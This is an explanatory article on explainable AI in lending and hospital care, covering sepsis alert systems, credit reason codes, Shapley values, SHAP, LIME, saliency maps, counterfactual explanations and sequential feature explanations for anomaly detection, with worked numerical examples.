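# Explaining AI predictions in banking and health care

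## Who needs a prediction explained, and what counts as an explanation

Banks and hospitals use predictive models, computer programs that use records of past cases to estimate how likely an event is. A bank may want to know whether a borrower will stop paying or whether a card payment is fraudulent, and a hospital may want to know whether a patient is about to become gravely ill. Many of these models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the calculation, so banks, hospitals and their software suppliers attach explanations to the predictions. An explanation may be a list of the inputs that most affected the prediction, a note of what would have changed it, or a paragraph of written reasoning. Researchers call the field explainable AI.

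### A refused loan and a sepsis alert

A woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank's scoring model uses details from her application, such as her income and whether she owns her home, and her credit report, the record of debts and repayments that credit bureaus collect from lenders. A traditional model uses about 10 to 20 such variables. The bank's model estimates the chance that she will default, based on the histories of earlier borrowers, some of whom defaulted. The bank then rescales the estimate to a score, usually between 300 and 850. Her score falls below the cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan. Neither she nor the loan officer can tell from the score why she received it. She will probably push harder for a reason if the bank has lent to her before on similar terms. Wilson (2025), in *Explainable AI in Finance*, gives that situation as an example of how a broken expectation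 prompts people to ask for reasons.

The second case is a hospital warning system for sepsis, a condition in which a whole-body inflammatory response damages the patient's organs and delayed treatment increases the risk of death. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which a team at Johns Hopkins University developed from five years of records at three hospitals. TREWS calculates a risk score from the patient's history and the measurements that accumulate in the electronic record. When the score is high and the patient also shows a sign of organ dysfunction, it raises an alert, and a doctor has to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives.

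The doctor who asks why gets a partial answer on the same screen, which lists the measurements in the model and puts stars beside the most important. To place the stars, the software replaces one value at a time with the population average, recalculates the risk and ranks the values by how far the risk moved. The doctor sees the stars but not the ranking. She has good reason to ask, because TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals, and only 38% of those that clinicians evaluated proved to be sepsis. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the system in May 2026, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026).

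### What each of them wants to know

The applicant, the loan officer and the doctor are end-users. Each receives a single prediction and either acts on it or is affected by it. A monitor is a person or team that checks a model's decisions across many cases. Examples include a bank's model validator, an auditor, a hospital safety team and a financial supervisor.

A refused applicant may want to contest the decision or to do better next time, and she needs different information for each. To contest the decision, she needs to know the real reasons for it, including those she can do nothing about, such as another person's debt in her file or a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. To do better next time, she needs to know what she can change. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, suggests that laypeople may be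 best served by a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. In its example, the bank would have approved a mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. This gives the applicant a target, but it helps her much less in contesting the decision because it leaves out every factor except debt.

The clinician has to decide within minutes whether to act. The 13 physicians and 7 nurses whom Henry and colleagues interviewed in 2018 and 2019 mostly did not expect that knowing the logic behind an alert would change their decision, and they had little interest in features like the stars. None of them fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed limits. They relied on examining the patient, how earlier alerts had turned out, colleagues' recommendations and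 published validation. One emergency physician wanted to know above all whether the patients in the validation study resembled those in the department.

These 20 interviews took place at one hospital where staff had unusually close contact with the developers, and Suchi Saria, whose laboratory created TREWS, is among the paper's authors. Other clinicians have complained about the algorithms' lack of transparency, though these did not. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff opinion, lists it among the reasons some professionals gave for distrusting sepsis alerts, along with false alarms and low precision. Clinicians may still mostly want an alarm with a good record, and ask for reasons when they don't have one.

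When a model flags a payment, a fraud analyst must find out whether anything is wrong with it, and an explanation gives her a place to start. Wilson mentions unusual spending patterns and mismatched locations as features an explanation can highlight. The analyst can check either against the account's records, so even an incomplete explanation may be useful if it leads her to the right record first.

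The monitor has the hardest question to answer, which is whether the model is right for the right reasons. A sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, shows why this matters. Epic released the first version in 2018. In 2019, Aquino described how one hospital had the model scan each patient's record every 15 minutes and show a pop-up once the score reached 6% in the emergency department or 8% on a ward. The company reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

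Researchers at Michigan then checked close to 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, leaving out alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in, and the figure fell to 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the developers had dated the onset of sepsis by the clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. The model had learned "clinician suspicion, not physiology", in the words of *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

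No single alert would have revealed this. If a doctor orders antibiotics, the patient's score then rises, and the patient does have sepsis, the alert looks like a success. The Michigan team found the fault by changing which predictions they counted, and did not need explanations of individual scores to do so. Anyone who recommends explanations to the people who monitor a model therefore has to show that they add something to this kind of ordinary testing.

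Epic's second version, released in 2022, does better on the same point. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted from the clinician's first sign of suspicion. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) studied the same version at Mass General Brigham in Boston. Using the definition of sepsis on which the hospitals had trained the model, the researchers found that the area under the curve did not fall when they kept only predictions from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions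 from before the first lactate test, another early step in sepsis care. The model may still depend partly on what doctors have already begun to suspect.

### Reading the model, or explaining it afterwards

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. For example, a scorecard might give 60 points for a steady income and 70 for a long credit history, subtract 25 for each missed payment and require 100 to pass. An applicant with both advantages and two missed payments scores 80 and fails, and she can check the sum herself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also count as interpretable decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of if-then rules, and generalised additive models, which calculate a separate contribution for each input and add them up. A post-hoc explanation, such as the stars in TREWS, comes from a separate procedure after the model has made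 its prediction.

Some models are more readable than others. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the view that people can take in only about seven rules at once. By that standard, a decision tree with several hundred branches is too large to understand in practice, even though it is nominally interpretable. Definitions also vary. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for being able to give reasons for its output, and they note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology roughly reverses the two definitions.

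Explanations can also be local, covering one case, or global, covering the behaviour of the whole model. Customers mostly want local explanations, while validators and regulators mostly want global ones. Interpretable models and post-hoc methods can each provide both kinds, although Wilson's comparison table lists interpretable models as global and post-hoc methods as local. The scorecard above explains both a single refusal and the lender's whole policy. Wilson herself describes a post-hoc method for explaining a whole model, which shuffles the values of a single input among all the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become.

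End-users do not always want local explanations, either. The emergency physician who asked about the validation study wanted to know about TREWS as a whole.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about how a prediction was made, because a separate procedure generates it. A readable calculation avoids this risk. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what actually produced the prediction, while its plausibility is the degree to which it seems right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

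Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone from certain postcodes and accepts everyone else. People in those postcodes also tend to have large debts for their income. The lender's explanation software uses only income and debt, finds that refused applicants usually owe a lot, and prints "debts too high in relation to income" on the letter. This convinces both the loan officer and the applicant. She pays off half her debt and applies again from the same address, and the model refuses her again. Someone checking a thousand such letters for discrimination would find only reasons that seem legitimate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note two known limits of explanation techniques that apply here, which are that an explanation may misstate the model's actual decision and that a misleading one can still look plausible. They add that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct,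 which makes the fault hard to catch in practice.

An explanation can also be useful to a hospital's safety team but not to the doctor. Wong and colleagues note that the first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor. If its pop-up came with the explanation "risk is higher because the patient is receiving antibiotics", that could be faithful, but the doctor who prescribed them would learn nothing from it. The safety team, however, would have strong evidence that the model was relying on doctors' own decisions if it saw the same explanation on many alerts. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

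### From scorecards to language models

For a long time lenders hardly needed a separate explanation. A credit scorecard usually rests on logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each input a fixed weight, so a lender that has to justify a refusal can look for the inputs that lowered the applicant's score most. Lenders condensed these into reason codes, short standard statements of what lowered a score. Hospitals had equally transparent tools. Before TREWS, the hospital in the study by Henry and colleagues used an alarm that went off when a patient met at least two criteria for systemic inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. Anyone could read that rule, but this was not enough to earn the trust of the clinicians, who disliked how the alarm fired repeatedly for the same patient, even after a doctor had ruled sepsis out. All 20 preferred TREWS, although none of them fully understood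 how it worked.

Models then grew harder to read. A gradient-boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before. The sum of hundreds of trees is hard to follow, even though any one tree is easy. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units with thousands or more adjustable numbers. Developers accepted models that were harder to read mainly because they expected better predictions. Epic's change from regression in version 1 to boosted trees in version 2 seems to be an example. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the old model's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model outperformed it at every site. But Epic also addressed earlier criticisms of its method and let hospitals tune the new model on their own patients, so it is unclear how much of the gain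 came from the trees.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Many used opaque models anyway and added post-hoc explanation methods, among them SHAP, a family of methods from 2017 that divides a prediction among its inputs. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, SHAP was one of the two techniques UK financial firms used most. Half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they were using, because they had bought it from someone else.

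Large language models, which generate text one word or word fragment at a time, make explanation harder still. They contain billions of adjustable numbers, and they select each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. They can also generate reasons for an answer, either beforehand, as a chain of thought, or afterwards, when a user asks. These reasons are usually fluent, which makes them plausible, but fluency is not evidence that those reasons led to the answer.

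Any of these explanations should be tested for whether it is faithful to the model and whether it helps the person who receives it. Researchers can test faithfulness on the model alone, for instance by changing an input that the explanation names and checking whether the prediction changes. Testing whether an explanation helps requires people and a measure that fits their task. It helps an applicant if she gets an error corrected or succeeds the next time, a fraud analyst if she reaches the fraudulent payments sooner, and a monitor if she finds faults that ordinary testing would have missed. For clinicians, it is not enough to measure whether they act on more of the correct alerts, because an explanation that makes every alert more convincing will also increase over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. Several of the clinicians who used TREWS worried about this,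 and one said they had seen colleagues stop assessing patients and let a tool tell them what to do.

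## Explanations that list the influential features

A credit scorecard assigns points to each feature of an application, so a lender can see where a refused applicant lost points. Researchers use the term "feature attribution" for the amount by which one input raised or lowered one prediction. Methods such as SHAP and LIME produce lists of feature attributions for models that don't assign separate points to each feature.

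### Reason codes from a scorecard

To build a scorecard, a lender sorts each feature into categories, such as bands of credit-card use, and compares how common each category is among past borrowers who defaulted and those who did not. Suppose 30% of the defaulters used more than 80% of their card limits, against 10% of the others. The band's "weight of evidence" is the natural logarithm of 30/10, or about 1.1. Logistic regression then multiplies each weight by a fitted coefficient (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*). The products and a constant add up to the log odds of default, which is the logarithm of the applicant's chance of defaulting divided by her chance of not defaulting. Lenders usually rescale the result and reverse its sign, so that more points mean less risk.

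Because the points add up, the gap between two applicants' scores splits into one difference for each feature. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) calculate each difference by multiplying the feature's coefficient by the gap between the two applicants' values. The lender still has to decide whom to compare the refused applicant with.

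Regulation B requires US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. In its official commentary on the rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes two acceptable methods for choosing those reasons (*Comment for 1002.9*). The lender can pick the features on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) mentions another method, "points below maximum", as an industry standard, which, as the name suggests, compares the applicant's points with the most that anyone can get.

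The choice can change the reasons even on a simple scorecard. The earlier scorecard gives 60 points for a steady income and 70 for a long credit history, subtracts 25 for each missed payment, and has a pass mark of 100. An applicant with a steady income, a short history and one missed payment scores 35. The averages for all applicants in this table are invented.

| Feature | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
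|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 60 | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| Credit history | 0 | 70 | 42 | 70 |
| Missed payments | −25 | −25 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 105 | 80 | 130 |

The only total slightly above 100 is 105, which applicants get with a steady income, a long credit history and one missed payment. Everyone who narrowly passed therefore has a missed payment, as the refused applicant does, so she falls short of them only on credit history. Compared with the average for all applicants, she falls short by 42 points on history and 15 on missed payments, so the lender can give both reasons. Compared with the maximum, she falls short by 70 points on history and 25 on missed payments.

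The group just above the cut-off also varies between banks, because each bank sets its cut-off according to how much risk it will accept (*Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities*, 2007, from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC, a US bank supervisor). So two banks could buy the same score, refuse the same applicant and give her different reasons.

If the reference is the maximum, anyone without a perfect score falls short on something. VantageScore's *You may receive negative reason codes, even with a high credit score* explains that credit scoring models always supply reason codes unless the score is perfect. Even a person with 825 points out of 850 gets a list of negative factors, although those factors have probably never kept them from getting a loan. A reason code alone therefore doesn't mean that something is badly wrong with a credit record.

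The last step is to put the reasons into words. FICO, another company that develops credit scores, publishes a list of codes with a standard statement for each. The CFPB commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so she normally sees only the top-ranked reasons. If changing the reference moves a feature from second place to fifth, that feature could drop out of her letter.

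A scorecard assigns the same weight of evidence to everyone in a band. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant who uses 85% of her credit gets the same value whether she has a fifteen-year record with no late payments or a two-year record with recent ones. A boosted-tree model can treat these two applicants differently, but it has no fixed table of points from which to take the reasons.

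### Dividing a prediction when features interact

Imagine a default model with three yes-or-no features: high card use, a missed payment and a short credit history. It predicts these risks of default:

| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 15% |
| High card use only | 20% | 25% |
| Missed payment only | 25% | 30% |
| High card use and a missed payment | 50% | 55% |

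A short history always adds 5 percentage points. High card use alone adds 10 points and a missed payment alone adds 15, but together they add 40. An applicant with all three features has a risk of 55%, which is 45 points above that of a reference applicant with none of them. The lender wants to divide the 45 points among the three features.

One way to measure each feature's influence is to reset a single value at a time, as the TREWS sepsis system does to place its stars. The applicant's risk falls by 25 points without high card use, by 30 without the missed payment and by 5 without the short history. These add up to 60, but the applicant's risk is only 45 points above the reference applicant's. If the lender instead starts from the reference applicant and adds one feature at a time, the increases are 10, 15 and 5, which add up to only 30. The totals differ because high card use and a missed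 payment add an extra 15 points only when they occur together, which the first method counts twice and the second leaves out. TREWS only ranks its measurements, so it has no total to match, but a lender that wants to account for the whole gap needs another rule.

Lloyd Shapley published one in 1953, for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among the players. Nair and colleagues apply it to refused credit, treating the features as the players and the gap between the two applicants as the gains. The share of feature *k* is

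$$\phi_k=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *n* is the number of features, and *S* is any set of features that leaves out *k*, including the empty set. The term *v(S)* is the model's prediction for a mixed record, which has the refused applicant's values for the features in *S* and the reference applicant's values for all the others. The square brackets contain the change in the prediction when feature *k* also switches to the refused applicant's value. The size of that change can depend on which features have already switched, so the formula averages it over all *n*! possible orders. The fraction in front is the proportion of those orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *k*.

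With three features, the weights are 1/3 when no other feature has switched, 1/6 when one particular feature has, and 1/3 when both have. The calculation for high card use has four lines:

| Already switched | Risk without high card use | Risk with it | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 20% | 10 | 1/3 |
| Missed payment | 25% | 50% | 25 | 1/6 |
| Short history | 15% | 25% | 10 | 1/6 |
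| Both | 30% | 55% | 25 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is 17.5 points. For the missed payment, the four changes are 15, 30, 15 and 30, and their weighted sum is 22.5. The short history adds 5 points every time, so its share is 5. The three shares add up to 45.

High card use gets its own 10 points plus half of the extra 15, and the missed payment gets its own 15 plus the other half. The equal split comes from Shapley's decision to treat all orders alike, not from the model. A different rule could divide the extra 15 points differently and still report every prediction correctly.

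Nair and colleagues prefer to divide the difference in log odds, because lenders typically fit these models on that scale. In the toy model, the choice of scale makes little difference. High card use accounts for 39% of the gap in percentage points and 38% of the gap in log odds, the missed payment for 50% and 49%, and the short history for 11% and 13%.

One demonstration of the method uses simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers, a neural network with ten features, and a rule that refuses anyone whose risk is above 25%. The reference applicant is a composite with the 75th-percentile value on each feature and has a risk of 1.6%. One refused applicant has a risk of 29.4%. Her short credit history accounts for 59.5% of the gap between her risk and the reference applicant's, and the number of times lenders requested her credit report in the past year accounts for 31.2%. A second applicant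 has a risk of 85.8%, and her overdue accounts make up about three quarters of the gap. A lender could easily turn both lists into reason codes, although nobody could follow the network's calculation directly.

### The same applicant against a different baseline

A lender measures an attribution against a baseline, which is a reference case or population. If the lender in the toy example picks a reference applicant who also has high card use, the baseline risk becomes 20%, which leaves only 35 points to divide. High card use gets none of them because the two applicants do not differ on it. The missed payment gets 30 because it raises the risk from 20% to 50%. If the reference applicant has a missed payment instead, the ranking changes again.

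| Reference applicant | Baseline risk | High card use | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | 10% | 17.5 | 22.5 | 5 |
| High card use | 20% | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Missed payment | 25% | 25 | 0 | 5 |

The model and the refused applicant are the same in every row, and every row adds up correctly. But if the lender gives two reasons in its refusal letter, those reasons depend on the baseline. They would be the missed payment and high card use with the first baseline, the missed payment and the short history with the second, and high card use and the short history with the third. Each letter would describe the model accurately, but it would be incomplete unless the lender also said whom it had compared the applicant with.

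Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a refusal in a simulated population of borrowers. They trained a boosted-tree model, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants and compared each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed. They first picked the 50 at random, then picked the 50 whom the trees had grouped most often with the refused applicant. This switch changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the random comparison groups but replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults changed it for only about 7%, so in this population the model's errors mattered considerably less than the choice of comparison group.

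One applicant had used 53% of her available credit and had an account at least 90 days overdue. Compared with the random references, late payments were the largest factor, contributing 1.87 units of log odds. Her credit use counted very slightly in her favour because the references had also used 53% on average. The more similar references had all paid late at some point but had used only 27% of their credit. Compared with them, the contribution of late payments fell to 0.61 and that of credit use rose to 1.14, so the leading reason changed. The researchers chose this applicant because the change was especially large, and the records were simulated, so her case doesn't show how often such a change would happen at a real bank.

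They do not specify which group a lender should use for comparison. Comparing a refused applicant with similar applicants leaves whatever they share out of the explanation, including serious faults, although it may seem fairer. Because the population was simulated, the researchers could also calculate how much each part of her record revealed about her true risk. Late payments revealed about twice as much as her use of credit, so a letter that gave only her use of credit as a reason would have left out the bigger problem.

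The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of her accounts counted against her when she was compared with the random references. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the population so that newer borrowers are less risky if they use a lot of their credit, and the model had learned this. The attribution was faithful to the model, but a loan officer would struggle to defend it to a customer. Nair and colleagues would prevent such results by constraining the model so that, for example, predicted risk can only rise with the number of missed payments and only fall with the length of the credit history. Their constrained network did slightly better on test data than an unconstrained one, with an area under the curve of 0.797 against 0.787.

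Using all applicants as the baseline creates a different problem for people who narrowly miss approval. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of Ruth, whose predicted chance of success is 73%, just too low for approval. The average in the dataset is 70%, so her Shapley values add up to plus 3 points. They explain why she scores slightly better than the average applicant, but she wants to know why the lender refused her.

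A monitor who compares the reasons from two models or two years has to hold the baseline fixed. If the cut-off moves or different people start to apply, the reasons can change even though the model stays the same.

### Estimating Shapley values for large models

The toy model required eight predictions, one for every combination of features. The number doubles with each added feature, reaching 1,024 for ten features and just over a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues consider exact calculation practical only up to about twenty features. A hospital model with 100 measurements would need more than 10³⁰ predictions for one patient.

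SHAP makes the problem manageable by using estimates and shortcuts. It defines *v(S)* as the model's average prediction when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the others are unknown. When all the features are unknown, *v(S)* is the average prediction for a population, which becomes the baseline. Software commonly fills in the unknown features with values from a sample of past records, called the background sample, and averages the resulting predictions. Suppose that half of the background sample in the toy example have none of the three features and the other half have only high card use. The baseline is then 15%, and the applicant's SHAP values are the averages of the first two rows in the table of baselines: 8.75 for high card use, 26.25 for the missed payment and 5 for the short history. The explanation therefore depends partly on the choice of background sample. When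 features are correlated, it also depends on whether the software fills in the unknown features from all records or only from similar ones.

Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, tries only a sample of the possible feature sets. It records the average prediction for each set, then fits a weighted linear regression in which every feature is either present or absent. The weights are largest for sets that contain very few features or nearly all of them. With this weighting, the regression coefficients approach the Shapley values as the number of sets grows. The results are estimates, so two runs on the same applicant can differ slightly.

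Tree SHAP is faster but works only with models built from decision trees. It follows every branch of a tree and tracks the proportion of feature sets that would lead to each endpoint, so it doesn't need to sample them. A boosted model's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, so the software can add up the values from each tree. The resulting Shapley values are exact for the user's chosen way of filling in unknown features.

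The figures that a user sees also depend on the scale on which the software averages. Sudjianto and Burakov consider two equally common kinds of record with log odds of 0 and 4, which correspond to risks of 50% and 98%. Averaging the log odds gives 2, or a risk of 88%, whereas averaging the risks gives 74%. Two tools that differ only in this scale could therefore start from different baselines.

Another choice is whether to group related features. The percentage of credit a borrower uses is her card balance divided by her limit, so switching only one of these three values produces a record that no real person could have. Sudjianto and Burakov switch all three at once, which also reduces computation. With six groups, they need only 64 predictions for each reference applicant. But the value for a group does not generally equal the sum of the values for its separate features, so a bank cannot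 get it by adding up ordinary Tree SHAP results. A large group value also does not show whether the letter to the borrower should mention a high balance or a low limit.

A SHAP value describes how a feature affected a score, which can differ from how much the feature reveals about the borrower. In the simulation, use of credit contributed an average of 0.42 units to the gap between refused applicants and the random references. For someone who already knew the rest of the record, it added an average of only 0.19 units of evidence about default, because late payments and recent applications had already shown much of the same financial stress. A monitor needs the second figure, which SHAP does not provide, to know whether a feature is worth keeping in the model.

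### Local approximations and heat maps

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, dates from 2016. It explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs for similar cases. The simple model *g* is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2+\Omega(g)$$

In this objective, *f* is the complex model, *x* is the applicant's record, and each *z* is an altered copy of that record. The weight π is larger for copies closer to the original, so the sum is small when *g* agrees with *f* near the applicant, even if they disagree elsewhere. The last term, Ω, penalizes complexity in *g*, such as a large number of features. The software generates the altered copies, gets the complex model's prediction for each, and fits *g* to those predictions. The explanation consists of the coefficients of *g*, which is usually a linear model with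 a handful of features.

The weights strongly affect the result, as the toy model shows. Suppose the altered copies are the eight combinations of features, there is no penalty for complexity, and a copy's weight halves with each feature that differs from the applicant's. The best linear fit then assigns 20 points to high card use, 25 to the missed payment and 5 to the short history. These add up to 50, although the true gap is 45, because LIME is designed to fit well near the applicant and its figures do not have to add up to the gap. If the weights fall much more steeply, the figures approach 25, 30 and 5, the same as when the lender resets one value at a time. With equal weights they are 17.5, 22.5 and 5, which are the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP uses weights that give the Shapley values for any model, whereas LIME users must choose how wide the neighbourhood should be, and no width is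 obviously right.

LIME also relies on randomly generated copies when there are too many combinations to try, so repeated runs can produce different lists. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues include instability among the known limitations of explanation techniques. Nair and colleagues object more specifically that in credit, a refused applicant may differ greatly from everyone who was approved, so LIME's linear approximation may fit well for applicants similar to her but be badly wrong for those who were approved.

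Some lenders may consider a cruder version of the same idea, in which they fit one simple model to the complex model's behaviour across all applicants and take the reason codes from the simple model. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* compares such a proxy with NeuroDecision, a commercial neural network that generates its own reason codes, and argues that the proxy's reasons do not comply with credit scoring regulations. The paper makes a case for a particular product, but the underlying concern is reasonable, because a proxy's reasons describe the real model only as far as the two models agree.

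Lists of features are not much use for medical images, because the inputs are thousands of pixels. Software can instead display the pixels' influence as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the scan. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the model's score for a condition such as pneumonia would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Another common kind, Grad-CAM, uses one of the last layers of the neural network, where each unit responds to a pattern in some region of the image. It weights these patterns by their effect on the score, adds them up and enlarges the result to the size of the scan, which produces a smoother but blurrier map. A radiologist can use either kind to see whether the model responded to the lung or to a label in the corner of the X-ray, but not what it responded to within the highlighted area, which might contain a shadow on the lung, the edge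 of a rib and a tube. Simple maps also measure sensitivity to tiny changes and have no baseline, so their values can't be checked against a total.

### Counterfactual explanations

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. If *f* is the predicted risk, *x* the refused applicant's record and *τ* the risk at which the lender starts to refuse, the explanation is the record *x′* that solves

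$$x'=\arg\min_{z\in A}\,d(x,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(z)<\tau$$

The function *d* measures the size of the change from *x* to *z*, and *A* is the set of records that the lender is willing to consider. Someone has to choose both. For example, *d* has to put a change of one missed payment and a change of ten percentage points in card use on the same scale, and the model does not specify how.

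Suppose the lender in the toy example refuses applicants at a risk of 30% or more. Without the missed payment, the applicant's risk would be 25%, and the lender would approve her. Without high card use it would be 30%, and without the short history it would be 50%, so the lender would still refuse her in either case. Removing the missed payment is therefore the only change to a single feature that would lead to approval.

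But she cannot undo a missed payment, unless it was recorded in error. Nair and colleagues suggest looking for the shortest route among the features that an applicant can change more easily. For her, this route is longer than the first, but she can take it. She would have to reduce her card use and wait until her credit history is no longer short, which together would lower the risk to 25%.

Reason codes can mislead the applicant here. If the lender compares her with someone who also has a missed payment, high card use accounts for 25 of the 30 points between them and becomes the first reason on the letter. She pays off her cards and applies again, but her risk is 30%, so the lender refuses her again. The letter correctly described the gap between her and the other person, but it did not include the information she needed to get approved.

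The list can also emphasise a large change when a small one would be enough. In the example from Nair and colleagues, the applicant with a risk of 29.4% was only 0.22 units of log odds over the cut-off, but 3.24 units from the reference applicant. Three recent requests for her credit report contributed 1.01 units. If each request has roughly the same effect, one fewer would probably have been enough for approval. Yet the list puts her short credit history first, with nearly 60% of the gap between her and the reference applicant.

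Counterfactuals also have weaknesses. The line between approval and refusal is estimated from data, as Nair and colleagues point out, so a change that only just crosses it is not a safe target. Tree models also make decisions in steps, so two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a step. There may be dozens of ways to reach approval, and *Rational Shapley Values* warns that Ruth would get either an artificially narrow selection or too many successful applicants to compare herself with usefully.

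It is also hard to change one feature without affecting others. A borrower who takes out a loan to clear her card balance reduces her card use, but she also adds a new account and another request for her credit report. The counterfactual held both constant. To predict her new score, the lender would need to know how her actions affect the rest of her record, and a model trained only to predict default does not capture this.

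## Explanations given in steps

A stepwise explanation presents its contents in order, such as features one at a time, events along a timeline or the sentences of a written argument, whereas a SHAP list or a counterfactual presents everything at once. For a small decision tree, the steps follow the order in which the model worked. In most other cases, separate software chooses the order after the model has made its prediction, but readers may still assume that the model worked in that order.

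### One feature at a time

An anomaly detector is a program that flags records unlike the rest. Many of the flagged records turn out to be harmless. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a computer user who copies and prints heavily for an innocent reason. An analyst has to separate such cases from real threats. If a record has thousands of features, she may overlook the ones that matter and miss a threat that the detector flagged.

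The researchers suggest showing her the features one by one, starting with the most informative, until she has seen enough to decide. They measure her effort by the "minimum feature prefix", the number of features she must see before she recognises a true anomaly.

The order comes from the detector, which estimates a density *f* that is high for common combinations of values and low for rare ones. It flags the records with the lowest density. Take a large card payment to a foreign merchant at night, with invented figures for how common its features are:

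| Features | Share of past payments |
|---|---|
| Large amount | 4% |
| Foreign merchant | 5% |
| Night | 10% |
| Large amount, foreign merchant | 3% |
| Large amount, night | 0.1% |
| Foreign merchant, night | 1% |
| All three | 0.05% |

The sequential marginal method starts with the rarest single feature, then keeps adding whichever feature makes the combination rarest. If $E_{i-1}$ is the set of features already shown, the next one is

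$$e_i=\arg\min_{j\notin E_{i-1}} f(x_{E_{i-1}},x_j)$$

The independent marginal method sorts the features by how rare each one is alone. Dropout methods start from the complete record and find the feature whose removal makes the record look most normal. The independent version removes each feature separately, while the sequential version also leaves out the features it has already chosen when it tests the next one.

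Imagine an analyst who judges a payment fraudulent once the features she has seen occur together in fewer than 1% of past payments.

| Method | Order | Features she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential marginal | Amount, night, merchant | 2 |
| Independent marginal | Amount, merchant, night | 3 |
| Independent dropout | Night, amount, merchant | 2 |
| Sequential dropout | Night, amount, merchant | 2 |

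The independent marginal method does worst here because customers often make large payments abroad, so the foreign merchant adds little once she knows the amount.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the methods on simulated analysts. They used seven public data sets with 3 to 11 features each. For each data set, they trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to estimate from any subset of the features how likely a record was to be normal. A simulated analyst recognised an anomaly once this probability fell to a threshold, and they averaged the results for thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. They built more than 10,000 test sets from the seven data sets and explained the true anomalies that the detector had ranked in its top 10%.

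All four methods required fewer features than a random order. The marginal methods were never significantly worse than dropout and were significantly better on four of the seven data sets. The researchers suspect that dropout gives too weak a signal at the start, when removing a single feature often changes the density very little. Sequential and independent versions performed almost equally well. But when the researchers replaced the detector's density with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, the sequential marginal method often beat the independent one. Considering features in combination therefore seems to help mainly when the detector and the analyst agree about what is suspicious. In a larger test on network intrusions, with 41 features per record, both marginal methods needed slightly more than one feature on average.

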